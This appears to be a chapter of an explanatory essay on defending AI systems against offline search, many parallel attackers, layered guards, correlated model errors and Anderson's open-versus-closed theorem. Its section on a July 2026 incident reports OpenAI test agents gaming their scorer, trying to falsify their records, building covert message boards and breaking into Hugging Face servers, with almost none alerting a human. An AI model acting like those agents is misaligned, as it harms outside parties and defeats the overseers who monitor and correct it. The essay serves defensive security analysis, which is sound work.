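In a January 2024 essay, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the danger of offline search. He was considering whether an AI could serve as a judge in a financial system with no central authority, where anyone who fools the judge can collect money. Blockhead (2024), a news site, quotes his dilemma. If the model is closed, nobody can verify how it works, and users have to trust its owner. If it is open, an attacker can run it at home, optimise attacks against it, and "then replay on the live network" whatever worked. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin eyes AI to help tackle Ethereum’s 'biggest technical risk'* notes that openness makes an AI model much more vulnerable to attack, whereas cryptography becomes truly secure only through open source.

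The formula for repeated attempts helps explain the difference. Anyone can read the programs that encrypt bank transfers, and experts who do so find mistakes that the developers then correct. An attacker can also practise on these programs offline for as long as they like. But the programs' security depends on a secret key, and a common type of key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. After a billion billion guesses, the chance of having found the right one is about 3 in 10^21. Here *p* is so small that no feasible number of guesses *n* gives an attacker a realistic chance of success, unless a flaw in the design allows something better than guessing.

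A model's safeguards don't offer the security of a cryptographic key. Each attempt may have a one in a thousand chance of success, many different inputs will work, and an attacker can use near misses to guide the search, whereas a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong one. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides. Public scrutiny finds weaknesses in models too, but as Zingg and colleagues pointed out, developers have no lightweight, reliable way to fix them.

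Buterin notes that closed models can still be attacked, because people can optimise attacks without knowing much about a model's internals. Experiments by Hughes and colleagues later confirmed this. He also doubts that cryptography could hide a model without adding too much computation, since AI already needs so much computing power. If too much is hidden, whoever chooses the training data can corrupt the model without anyone noticing. Keeping a model closed does leave the attacker searching online, which helps defenders only if the developer is watching.

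### Catching the search, or getting there first

How much watching helps is easy to calculate. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the developer catches each failed attempt, and shuts the attacker out for good, with probability *d*. The search ends with a success or with the attacker's exclusion, and the chance that the success comes first is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

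If *p* is 0.001 and the developer has a 5 per cent chance of catching each failure, the attacker succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. If the developer catches only one failure in a thousand, the attacker succeeds about half the time. If the developer catches every failure, the attacker's chance of success is *p*, or one in a thousand.

Shlegeris argues that a spy inside an AI company may never get to a hundredth attempt. This assumes that *d* is high and that the company can keep out a spy it catches, because it knows who its employees are and can fire them. The operator of a public service rarely knows its customers that well, and a banned customer can return under another name. Identity checks for the most sensitive uses would bring a public service closer to Shlegeris's case, with some loss of privacy and convenience.

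None of this stops a prepared input that works the first time. A suggestion by Shlegeris, also published by Redwood Research, could do so by keeping the AI guard from reading any text that the suspect was free to choose. For example, an AI that investigates unusual network traffic can look at times, amounts and destinations without reading what the suspicious program wrote. Even a perfect copy of the guard is then of little use to attackers, because they have hardly any way to deliver an input that worked on the copy. This approach works for some kinds of monitoring but not for the bank's assistant, which has to read whatever the customers write.

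Defenders can also search for attacks before anyone else does. Before release, a developer has the weights, the filters and the full service, while an attacker with a stolen or similar model has only some of these. The developer can run agents like those in *Claudini* against its own system for weeks. The attacks it finds are useful if they lead it to fix the cause, as with the bank's lookup program. Training a model to resist particular known attacks is less dependable. MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers were both defences of that kind, and new attacks defeated them. Nasr and colleagues add that a test can never prove a defence sound, and that the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

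A developer that hosts its model can change it after a theft. The stolen copy then no longer matches the live system, and the attacker must again hope that inputs that work on the copy also work on the live system. How much this helps depends on how much the developer changes. The MELON result gives a rough idea of how much less often attacks succeed when the attacker practises without part of the target. Attackers who didn't know about the defence still succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for those who knew all about it. The examples of imitated filters also suggest that an approximate match is often enough. A small update will probably stop only some of the prepared inputs, so the developer would do better to keep changing the model and its filters than to rely on one patch. Users of an open-weight model who don't install the new version still run the version the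 attacker practised on.

### A proxy for a person

Pope's thought experiment about a proxy model suggests that human reviewers may be vulnerable to offline search even though nobody can copy them. In it, somebody trains a model to respond as one particular person would, then searches the model for words that will sway that person. The target receives only the final message.

In principle, an attacker could also use a model to search for attacks on a person. At the bank, they might collect a reviewer's emails, her posts and as many of her past decisions as possible, and train a model to predict which requests she will approve. They could then try 10,000 versions of a request on the model and send her the best one. The researchers who imitated Proofpoint's filter did much the same, since they also worked only from decisions they could observe.

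In practice, a person is a much harder target than the email filter, which scored as many messages as the researchers sent it, all by the same fixed rules. The reviewer leaves far fewer decisions to learn from, and they depend partly on things missing from the model's data, such as how she slept or what a colleague told her at lunch. The attacker can't look inside her brain to improve the proxy, and can't test it against her often, because each test is a live attempt that she may remember. She also keeps learning, so the proxy goes out of date. These limits keep *t*, the chance of transfer, low.

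The reward for success is smaller as well, since a message written for one reviewer may do nothing to the next.

Fraudsters have long got around these obstacles by searching across many people instead of many versions of one person. If a fraudulent email fools 1 in 20,000 recipients, sending it to a million people produces about 50 victims, and the sender can reuse the wording that worked best. Each recipient sees only one attempt, so the others give them no reason to be suspicious. Each reviewer is as hard to fool as before, but a bank with 5,000 employees who can each approve a payment gives an attacker 5,000 independent first attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the attacker has a more than 99 per cent chance of fooling at least one employee, unless the employees warn each other about the strange email.

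## Many instances at once

A fraudster who sends one email to a million people makes a million attempts, but a filter that recognises the email stops them all. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) makes the same point about worms and botnets, which attack from thousands of hijacked computers. Their attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed because each one does the same thing, whereas AI agents could make every attempt different.

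An attacker with thousands of instances can make more attempts, work faster, or have the instances share what they find, and a defence that copes with one of these may fail against another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organisations that are slow to install security updates, sometimes because they assume that nobody will bother to attack them. It predicts that AI will bring them more attackers more often (an effect of number) and let attackers exploit new flaws earlier (an effect of speed).

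### Layers against numbers

Most organisations don't rely on a single defence. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, considers a target behind *n* layers of defence, each of which fails to stop an attempt with probability *p*. An attempt gets through only if every layer fails, which happens with probability *p*^*n*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds then follows from the formula for repeated attempts:

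*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

Suppose the bank has a filter on incoming messages, an assistant trained to refuse, and a check on outgoing replies, and that each lets through 10 per cent of attacks. One attempt in 1,000 passes all three, so 1,000 attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A fourth layer of the same quality cuts this to about 10 per cent. The attacker then needs 10,000 attempts to get back to 63 per cent, and each further layer multiplies that number by ten. Lohn's main result is that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in independent attacks.

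The number of extra layers needed depends on how often each layer fails. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the chance that any of five attempts succeeds to 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, keeping the chance that low for five million attempts takes 16 or 17 more layers, or six more with layers that fail 10 per cent of the time. Lohn notes that layers also cost money and get in the way of honest users. If each layer wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the bank's customers, four layers block about 4 per cent and twenty block about 18 per cent.

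The model gives every layer the same *p*, which is cautious. Two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks, whereas a perfect layer and a useless one let through none, even though their average failure rate is the same. The assumption that layers fail independently is much more favorable to the defender.

### Layers with the same flaw

If the bank's layers are all instances of one model and the same inputs fool each of them, an attempt that passes the first layer passes the rest, so the bank effectively has one layer. The attacker then has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through within 44 attempts, and is practically certain to get through within 1,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven methods for making AI safe with seven ways they can fail, and notes more generally that methods which all failed under the same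 conditions would add no protection to each other.

Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses matters when an attacker can make many attempts. If one attempt in a hundred hits a weakness that all the layers share, at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly hit it, whether the bank has three layers or thirty. To keep that risk below 10 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the weakness must be hit by fewer than about one attempt in 10,000. Lohn's exponential advantage therefore lasts only until the shared weaknesses become the easiest way in, after which another layer helps only if it doesn't have them.

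Several instances of one guard can stop an attack that a single instance would miss. The jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found worked only about 20 per cent of the time when tried again, and an input with that success rate would get past three fresh instances in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. But an attacker who has a copy of the guard can search for an input that works 99 per cent of the time, which would get past all three 97 per cent of the time.

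Sameness also helps the defender. A flaw found by testing one instance is known for all of them, and when an attacker needs only one flawed instance, identical instances make it less likely that there is one to find. Say the bank runs 1,000 instances of its assistant, any of which could leak the customer database, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of having a given flaw. If the instances were as different as people, about ten would have the flaw, and an attacker who tried them all would almost certainly find one. If they are identical, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has it and a 1 per cent chance that all do, although the expected number of flawed instances is still ten.

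So identical instances help the defender when a single failure anywhere can cause the harm, while different ones help when the harm requires every layer to fail. The bank would benefit from running the same thoroughly tested assistant at every counter, with guards of a different kind behind it. But if the tests miss a flaw, an attack that exploits it at one counter will work at all of them.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

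The bank could buy its guards from different companies, but exam results suggest this would help less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

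Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests guards may become more alike as they improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection between them.

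Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both people and models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of these they all picked the same wrong answer out of nine. A mistake in the answer key could explain a case like that, but the reason models used as guards agree makes no difference to an attacker.

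A simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to layered defence. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews, but about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, and the models correctly ranked them low. But the difference is large enough to show that multiplying the failure rates of 20 models as if they were independent can give a badly wrong answer.

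The benefit of having several models also depends on how the bank combines their verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Nobody can tell in advance which model will be right on an exam question, but a bank doesn't need to know, because it can block a message whenever any guard flags it and accept more false alarms. All 15 models still failed together on about 1 question in 60, compared with about 1 in 33,000 if each had been wrong half the time, independently of the others.

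These tests measured ordinary mistakes that nobody was trying to cause. An attacker who looks for inputs that fool several guards at once may find more overlap in their mistakes than the tests showed. A layer that isn't a language model is less likely to share the guards' weaknesses. Examples are a cap on outgoing data and the bank's repaired lookup program, which opens only the current customer's account.

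### Faster attacks and attackers that learn

Some layers don't need to hold, as long as they delay the attacker until somebody notices. In Lohn's version of this, an attacker takes a time *τ* to get past each layer, while the defender discovers intruders at a rate *λ*. The chance of getting past *n* layers undiscovered is

*e*^(−*λτn*).

If AI doubles the speed of both sides, *τ* halves and *λ* doubles, so *λτ* stays the same, and so does the chance that a single attack succeeds. Faster attackers can fit more attacks into a week, but a few extra layers offset that, just as they offset a larger number of attackers. The effect is much larger if only the attackers speed up. With twenty layers and *λτ* equal to 1, an attack succeeds about twice in a billion tries. If the attackers alone become twice as fast, it succeeds about 45,000 times in a billion, more than 20,000 times as often.

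It is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Lohn points out that many steps of an attack are already automatic, or have to wait for something AI can't hurry, such as a person opening an email. Attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attacks down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts after failed logins.

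So far each attempt has been independent of the others. Lohn also considers an attacker who learns, and who can always get past a layer again after doing so once. If one attempt in ten gets past a given layer, this attacker fails nine times on average before succeeding. Each extra layer therefore adds an average of nine failures instead of multiplying the attacker's work by ten.

| Layers, each passed 10% of the time | Chance that 1,000 independent attempts include a success | The same, if all layers share one flaw | Average failures before a learning attacker gets through |
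|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 9 |
| 2 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 18 |
| 3 | 63% | Over 99% | 27 |
| 4 | 10% | Over 99% | 36 |
| 5 | 1% | Over 99% | 45 |

Detection restores much of the protection that defenders lose when attackers can learn. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who needs 36 attempts goes undetected about 16 per cent of the time, and each further layer cuts that chance by more than a third. In Lohn's example, 100,000 learning attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, with a 5 per cent chance of detection per attempt. The chance that any of them succeeds is below 5 per cent, and doubling the number of layers reduces it to about one in a hundred million.

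This result assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching an attacker. It also assumes that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned. Lohn thinks they would be reluctant to share this because defenders might be listening.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents told each other what they had learned. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

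OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on one began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. On 8 July, some of these agents discovered they could leave messages in an internal service that all the agents used to fetch software. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

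The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed on parts of them. Some agents tried to find out how the scorer worked, and others looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to learn more about the scorer, and hundreds switched to that project within hours. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

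About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual filters against hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using the same service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July the company replaced the service, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

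METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the dates it covers and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which meant instances of Sol were reporting on a group that included other instances of Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and says it can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in models that grade other models. The graders mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it themselves, so they overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company.

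### How many attackers were there?

Whether 1,200 instances count as one attacker or 1,200 matters for defence. Against Lohn's 15 layers, a lone attacker has to make about 285 failed attempts without being caught, and has about a 1 in 2 million chance of doing so. If 1,200 attackers share nothing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 in 1,900.

If the 1,200 agents share everything, they need the same 285 failures in total. A defender who catches 5 per cent of the attempts and removes only the agent responsible each time will remove about 14 agents. The others will keep what those 14 had learned and are almost certain to succeed. But if the defender stops every agent and repairs every layer at the first detection, the group's chance of success falls to that of a single attacker, 1 in 2 million. The on-call staff in June had detected the activity, so by this reckoning the decision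 not to stop the test did more harm than any weakness in the monitoring.

Real sharing was less efficient than this. Agents got in each other's way, impersonated each other by accident, and in one case announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. METR finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Even so, it believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. This was partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only the others, which criminals who each want the money for themselves would be unlikely to do.

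Stricter isolation would have stopped the messages, but the agents would still have been similar. After OpenAI erased the old board, agents started two new ones within hours of each other, and the founder of the main one didn't know about the other. METR believes that two agents also invented personal mailboxes independently. Agents understood messages that seem too terse to follow, and METR suggests this was because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks. OpenAI adds that the research model went through training while agents were already using an earlier message board, and that this training rewarded such improvised communication.

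The agents also shared their mistakes. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks, but from reading the research paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI used no such check, and as METR understands it, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Hundreds of instances instead spent days trying to pass the expected check by deception, and attacked another company in the process.

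The number of agents didn't provide an internal safeguard either. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would be about 6 in a million. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some saw no way to reach anybody, so a channel for reports might have helped. But a company that uses thousands of instances of one model as guards shouldn't count on them to decide independently whether to report a problem.

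### What makes instances differ

Instances of one model can still have different instructions, tasks and memories. In July the task made a large difference to how agents behaved. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. An engineer who had tried the model on a few solvable tasks, with little time to reason, might well have seen nothing wrong.

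A model's instructions and surrounding software also affect its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. If the figures are right, a test of a bare model, without those instructions and software, is weak evidence of how the model behaves in a product, and an attack that works on a bare copy may fail on the live system.

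A hundredfold reduction in risk also helps less when there are many instances. If the risk per agent falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the company runs 10,000 agents, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one misbehaves. If that agent can post messages that the others read, it may lead them to misbehave too.

Memory makes instances drift apart if each has its own experiences, but the message board made them more alike because they all read the same messages. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and one summed up its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to send a deceptive email. Resetting an agent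 erased its recent memory but didn't separate it from the group, because the board still held its messages, and some agents kept backups of their notes there.

A fine-tuned model may keep the weaknesses of the original. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that handles only text with a related one that also handles images. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. But Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all of another Llama model's refusals with a little training. Fine-tuning seems to change mainly the behaviour it targets. A bank that adapts a public model to its own business should therefore assume that attacks on the original will often work on its version, unless it has trained specifically against them.

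Varying the prompt or the amount of randomness takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, but Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which neither eliminated the similarity among one model's outputs. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because an instruction can make a model much less likely to do something without giving it a wider range of ideas. A guard needs different ideas from other guards to catch what they miss.

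OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another. In July, the barriers between the agents and the barriers between the agents and the internet had depended on the same internal service. The company is now adding two separate layers of network isolation and tools that can halt a whole class of tests at once. It also suspected models derived from the research model because of their similarity to it, and stopped them along with the research model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job that used this family of models, but six days later it found one more version still running.

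## Does equal access give equal advantage?

In most of the cases so far, one side held something the other lacked, such as the weights, the logs or more instances. Suppose the bank screens its messages with a public guard model. The bank's engineers and a gang of fraudsters can both download the model, rent the same processors and run the same search agents. When the engineers find an input that fools the guard, they repair it, whereas the gang uses such an input to steal money. If both search equally well, it seems that neither should gain an advantage.

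Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. He was writing about ordinary software, where people had long argued over whether to publish source code. Supporters said that more readers would find more flaws, which programmers could then fix. Opponents replied that attackers could read the code too.

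### Anderson's theorem

A fuller version of the argument, by Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, starts from the way testing works. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. After ten minutes they may find one that shows up about every ten minutes, and after half an hour perhaps one that shows up every 42 minutes. If bug *i* shows up on average *r_i* times per hour, the chance that it is still undetected after *t* hours is *e*^(−*r_i* *t*). Adding up what all the bugs still contribute gives the failure rate to expect after *t* hours:

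sum of *r_i* × *e*^(−*r_i* *t*) ≈ *K* / *t*.

The constant *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. (The formula in the body of the paper omits the factor *r_i*, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

After *t* hours of testing, testers will almost certainly have removed the frequent bugs, and the very rare ones hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from bugs that show up about once in *t* hours, and the failure rate is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. This approximation holds if there are many bugs whose frequencies vary widely, with about as many that show up once in 10 to 100 hours as once in 100 to 1,000. If *K* is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in 10,000 hours. An attacker looking for security flaws is another tester, and needs about 10,000 hours to find one.

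Suppose that hiding the source code makes bugs *h* times harder to find. An attacker without the code then finds them at a rate of only *K* / (*ht*). But if the defenders also had to test without the code, their *t* hours of testing achieved only as much as *t* / *h* hours with it, which left *h* times as much for the attacker to find. The two effects cancel, and the rate is *K* / *t* again.

Anderson cites an estimate that *h* lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. With *h* = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, the formula gives these times for an attacker to find a flaw:

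| | Attacker has full access | Attacker lacks the code |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders tested with full access | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Defenders tested without the code | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

The theorem covers the two cases in which both sides search under the same conditions, and the attacker needs 10,000 hours in each. A developer that keeps its weights private does better than this, because it can test with full access and attackers can't. If it publishes the weights, the attacker's time falls from 50,000 hours to 10,000. To make up for this, outsiders would have to use their new access to add 40,000 hours of testing and tell the developer what they find. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that publishing weights leaves defenders no worse off.

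Anderson expects the developer's head start from private testing to matter little. A software company may have dozens of employees test a program for months with the source code, but tens of thousands of customers then try it out without the code, and their effort soon dwarfs the earlier work. But AI developers can set thousands of instances to test a model before release, so their private testing doesn't have to be small.

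### What tips the balance

The proof assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that they are independent of one another, that testers come across them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it turns up. Anderson doesn't claim that real systems meet these conditions. He compares his theorem to one in economics, by which several kinds of auction should raise the same amount of money. When European governments auctioned radio spectrum, the British and Danish governments raised huge sums and the Dutch and Austrian ones very little, because the theorem's conditions did not hold. He wants his own theorem to direct attention to the conditions that make the difference. He gives a long list, including these:

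- Hostile testers find more than testers whom the vendor pays, which helps attackers.
- Attackers can concentrate on one dull, neglected part of a program, while volunteers mostly fix what irritates them.
- Programmers may write more carefully if they know that strangers will read their work, which lowers *K* for open systems.
- New code brings new bugs, so a vendor that keeps adding features may never benefit from its earlier testing.
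- Vendors delay repairs. One of them spent the entire grace period before Anderson's team published a flaw arguing about which department was to blame.

The formula also describes only the long run. Suppose defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours when a new AI model makes everybody's search ten times faster. On the first day, an attacker who uses the model needs 1,000 hours to find a flaw. Every hour that the defenders run the model adds one hour to the attacker's time, so after 9,000 hours of testing the attacker needs 10,000 hours again. A hundred instances could do that testing in less than four days, if somebody repaired the flaws as fast as the instances found them. But an attacker with a hundred instances would need only 10 hours to find a flaw on the first day.

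Another of Anderson's exceptions may matter even more for AI. If a system has a million bugs and each shows up once in a billion hours, together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours finds only about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1 per cent of the total, and the attacker still needs about 1,000 hours. The formula *K* / *t* fails here because the bugs are all equally rare. Anderson concludes that a large number of improbable bugs favours attack over defence, however the two sides share access.

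### When both sides search harder

Anderson's attacker and defender gain equally from easier searching in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens as both put in more effort, and find that the answer changes along the way. In their model, a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender *D*. The two search independently, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to hold

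*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws in all, the attacker holds 0.9 such flaws on average if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. A little searching by both sides mostly turns up different flaws, which gives the attacker ways in. A great deal of searching leaves the defender with hardly anything to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does much less than half the work, because the attacker goes round the end.

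A simplified model turns this into a chance of attack. Suppose a system has ten flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *x*, and an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of success is

1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^10.

It is about 61 per cent when *x* is 0.1, rises to 94 per cent at 0.5, returns to 61 per cent at 0.9 and falls to about 10 per cent at 0.99. If better AI raised both sides from 0.1 to 0.5, the defender would be worse off. Raising both to 0.9 would return the defender to the starting point, and the defender would gain only above that level.

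The advantage eventually shifts to the defender only if enough effort can cover every point the attacker might use. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this holds for a warship under missile attack, because the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works half the time, then on average 5 out of 10 missiles get through, or 50 out of 100. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors therefore always helps the attacker. Whether equal access to AI favours defenders in the end depends on whether they can find and fix all of a system's flaws or whether new ones keep turning up.

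### Running out of flaws in software

The answer differs between ordinary software, where models help people find flaws, and the models themselves. A flaw in ordinary software is usually a specific mistake. For example, the bank's old lookup program opened any account the assistant requested. A programmer then added a check on whose account it was, which blocked every conversation that could exploit the mistake, including those nobody had thought of.

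Defenders can in principle find every flaw in a program, but programmers keep adding new ones. If programmers introduce five flaws a month and defenders take two months on average to find each one, the program contains about ten unknown flaws at any time. A model that halves the search time cuts this to five. If the same model also helps programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, the number returns to ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would be decisively favoured if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

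*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers attackers whose AI systems are better than any human expert. Even these attackers need flaws to exploit, and defenders working on the same scale might already have fixed most of them. AI might also help programmers prove mathematically that more systems are free of certain flaws, leaving defenders with fewer places to watch. Lohn presents this as a possibility and notes the common view that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time.

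### Running out of flaws in a model

A language model can take any text as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token messages. Even if only one in 10^100 of them fooled the bank's guard, there would still be 10^370 bad inputs, so no list of them could be complete.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the bank's lookup program also accepted endless conversations, and a single check dealt with all the bad ones. The important number is how many bad inputs one repair removes. Using the replays, the engineers had traced the bank's leak to the assistant's habit of looking up any account number it read. Retraining might remove that habit, or it might only teach the assistant to ignore account numbers in emails from landlords. The engineers can't tell which by reading the weights, so they have to test other kinds of message.

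Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, believe that the narrow outcome is typical. They compare current safety training to the long arms race in computer security, in which defenders patch one attack and attackers sidestep the patch. In their view, jailbreak fixes target the mechanism of a specific attack and may leave many similar attacks open. They argue by analogy rather than from measurements, but their view fits the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose new attacks defeated defences trained on known attacks.

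Testing and repair seem to protect a model more than they would if each repair removed only a few inputs. In that case, the model would resemble Anderson's system with a million rare bugs, and years of testing would make little difference. UK AISI's experts needed much longer to break the safeguards of the newer of two models, though part of the improvement may come from filters around the model. The attacker's time still grew with the developers' effort, as it does in Anderson's formula. However, Lohn observes that more complex AI has historically offered more ways to deceive it, which would mean a higher *K* for each new generation.

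Models also break an assumption that appears only in the proof of Anderson's theorem, that a bug never returns once fixed. A programmer can change one line of a program without altering the rest, but retraining can shift weights throughout a model, so one repair may undo an earlier one. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless training can weaken refusals. When a developer replaces the model altogether, some of the testing done on the old one no longer applies. With replay, the developer can easily save every attack it has found and run them all against each new version. This catches old attacks that work again, but not new ones.

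Defenders do best when they can deal with a whole class of flaws at once. Anderson gives the example of stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into a part of its memory than fits there and overwrites what comes next. The similarity of these bugs first helped attackers, who could write one program to bombard many systems with unsuitable inputs. It later helped defenders, who developed tools that detect or block the whole class. But similar bugs can also ruin a system. The processors that protect the PINs of cash cards attracted little attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

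For language models, most repairs that remove a whole class of failures are made outside the finished weights. The bank's new lookup program is one example, and leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data is another. Nobody has a comparable repair for jailbreaks in general, so a bank that relies on its guard's judgement can expect more failures of kinds it has already repaired.

### Copies that nobody can repair

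A repair also has to reach the copy that the attacker needs to get past. The bank can retrain its own public guard model, or install a new version if the developer releases one. The gang practises on a separate copy, but the money is behind the bank's, so every repair to the bank's copy sets the gang back. In this case, both sides have equal access to the weights and can act on what they find.

The situation is different if the gang runs its own copy of an open-weight or stolen model, for example to write fraudulent emails. Even if the developer finds every flaw in the model's safeguards and repairs its own version, the gang will not install the repairs. The gang hardly needs a jailbreak, because it can cheaply remove the model's refusals. The developer's findings therefore don't help prevent this misuse, even though both sides have the same weights.

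In the ten-flaw model, the chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on repairs. The table gives that chance if repairs always work, if each repair has a one in ten chance of failing, and if nobody can repair the copy.

| Chance that a side finds any given flaw | Repairs always work | One repair in ten fails | No repairs possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | Over 99% |
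| 90% | 61% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 68% | Over 99% |

The quality of repairs hardly matters when both sides find few flaws, but it matters more than anything else when both find nearly all of them. If the defender doesn't repair flaws, better searching helps only the attacker. Even a defender who finds 99 per cent of the flaws but botches a tenth of the repairs faces about the same risk as one who barely searches.

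The number of flaws also matters. If the system had 1,000 flaws instead of ten, a defender who found 99 per cent of them and repaired each one perfectly would still almost certainly be attacked, because about ten flaws would remain and the attacker would find nearly all of them. To reduce the risk to 10 per cent against an equally good attacker, the defender could miss only about one flaw in 10,000.

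### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The calculation so far assumes that each side searches independently. The defender is much better off if the attacker finds the same flaws, because the defender will have repaired them. If each side finds half of the ten flaws, and the defender has found 90 per cent of those the attacker finds, the chance of a successful attack is 40 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when the searches are independent.

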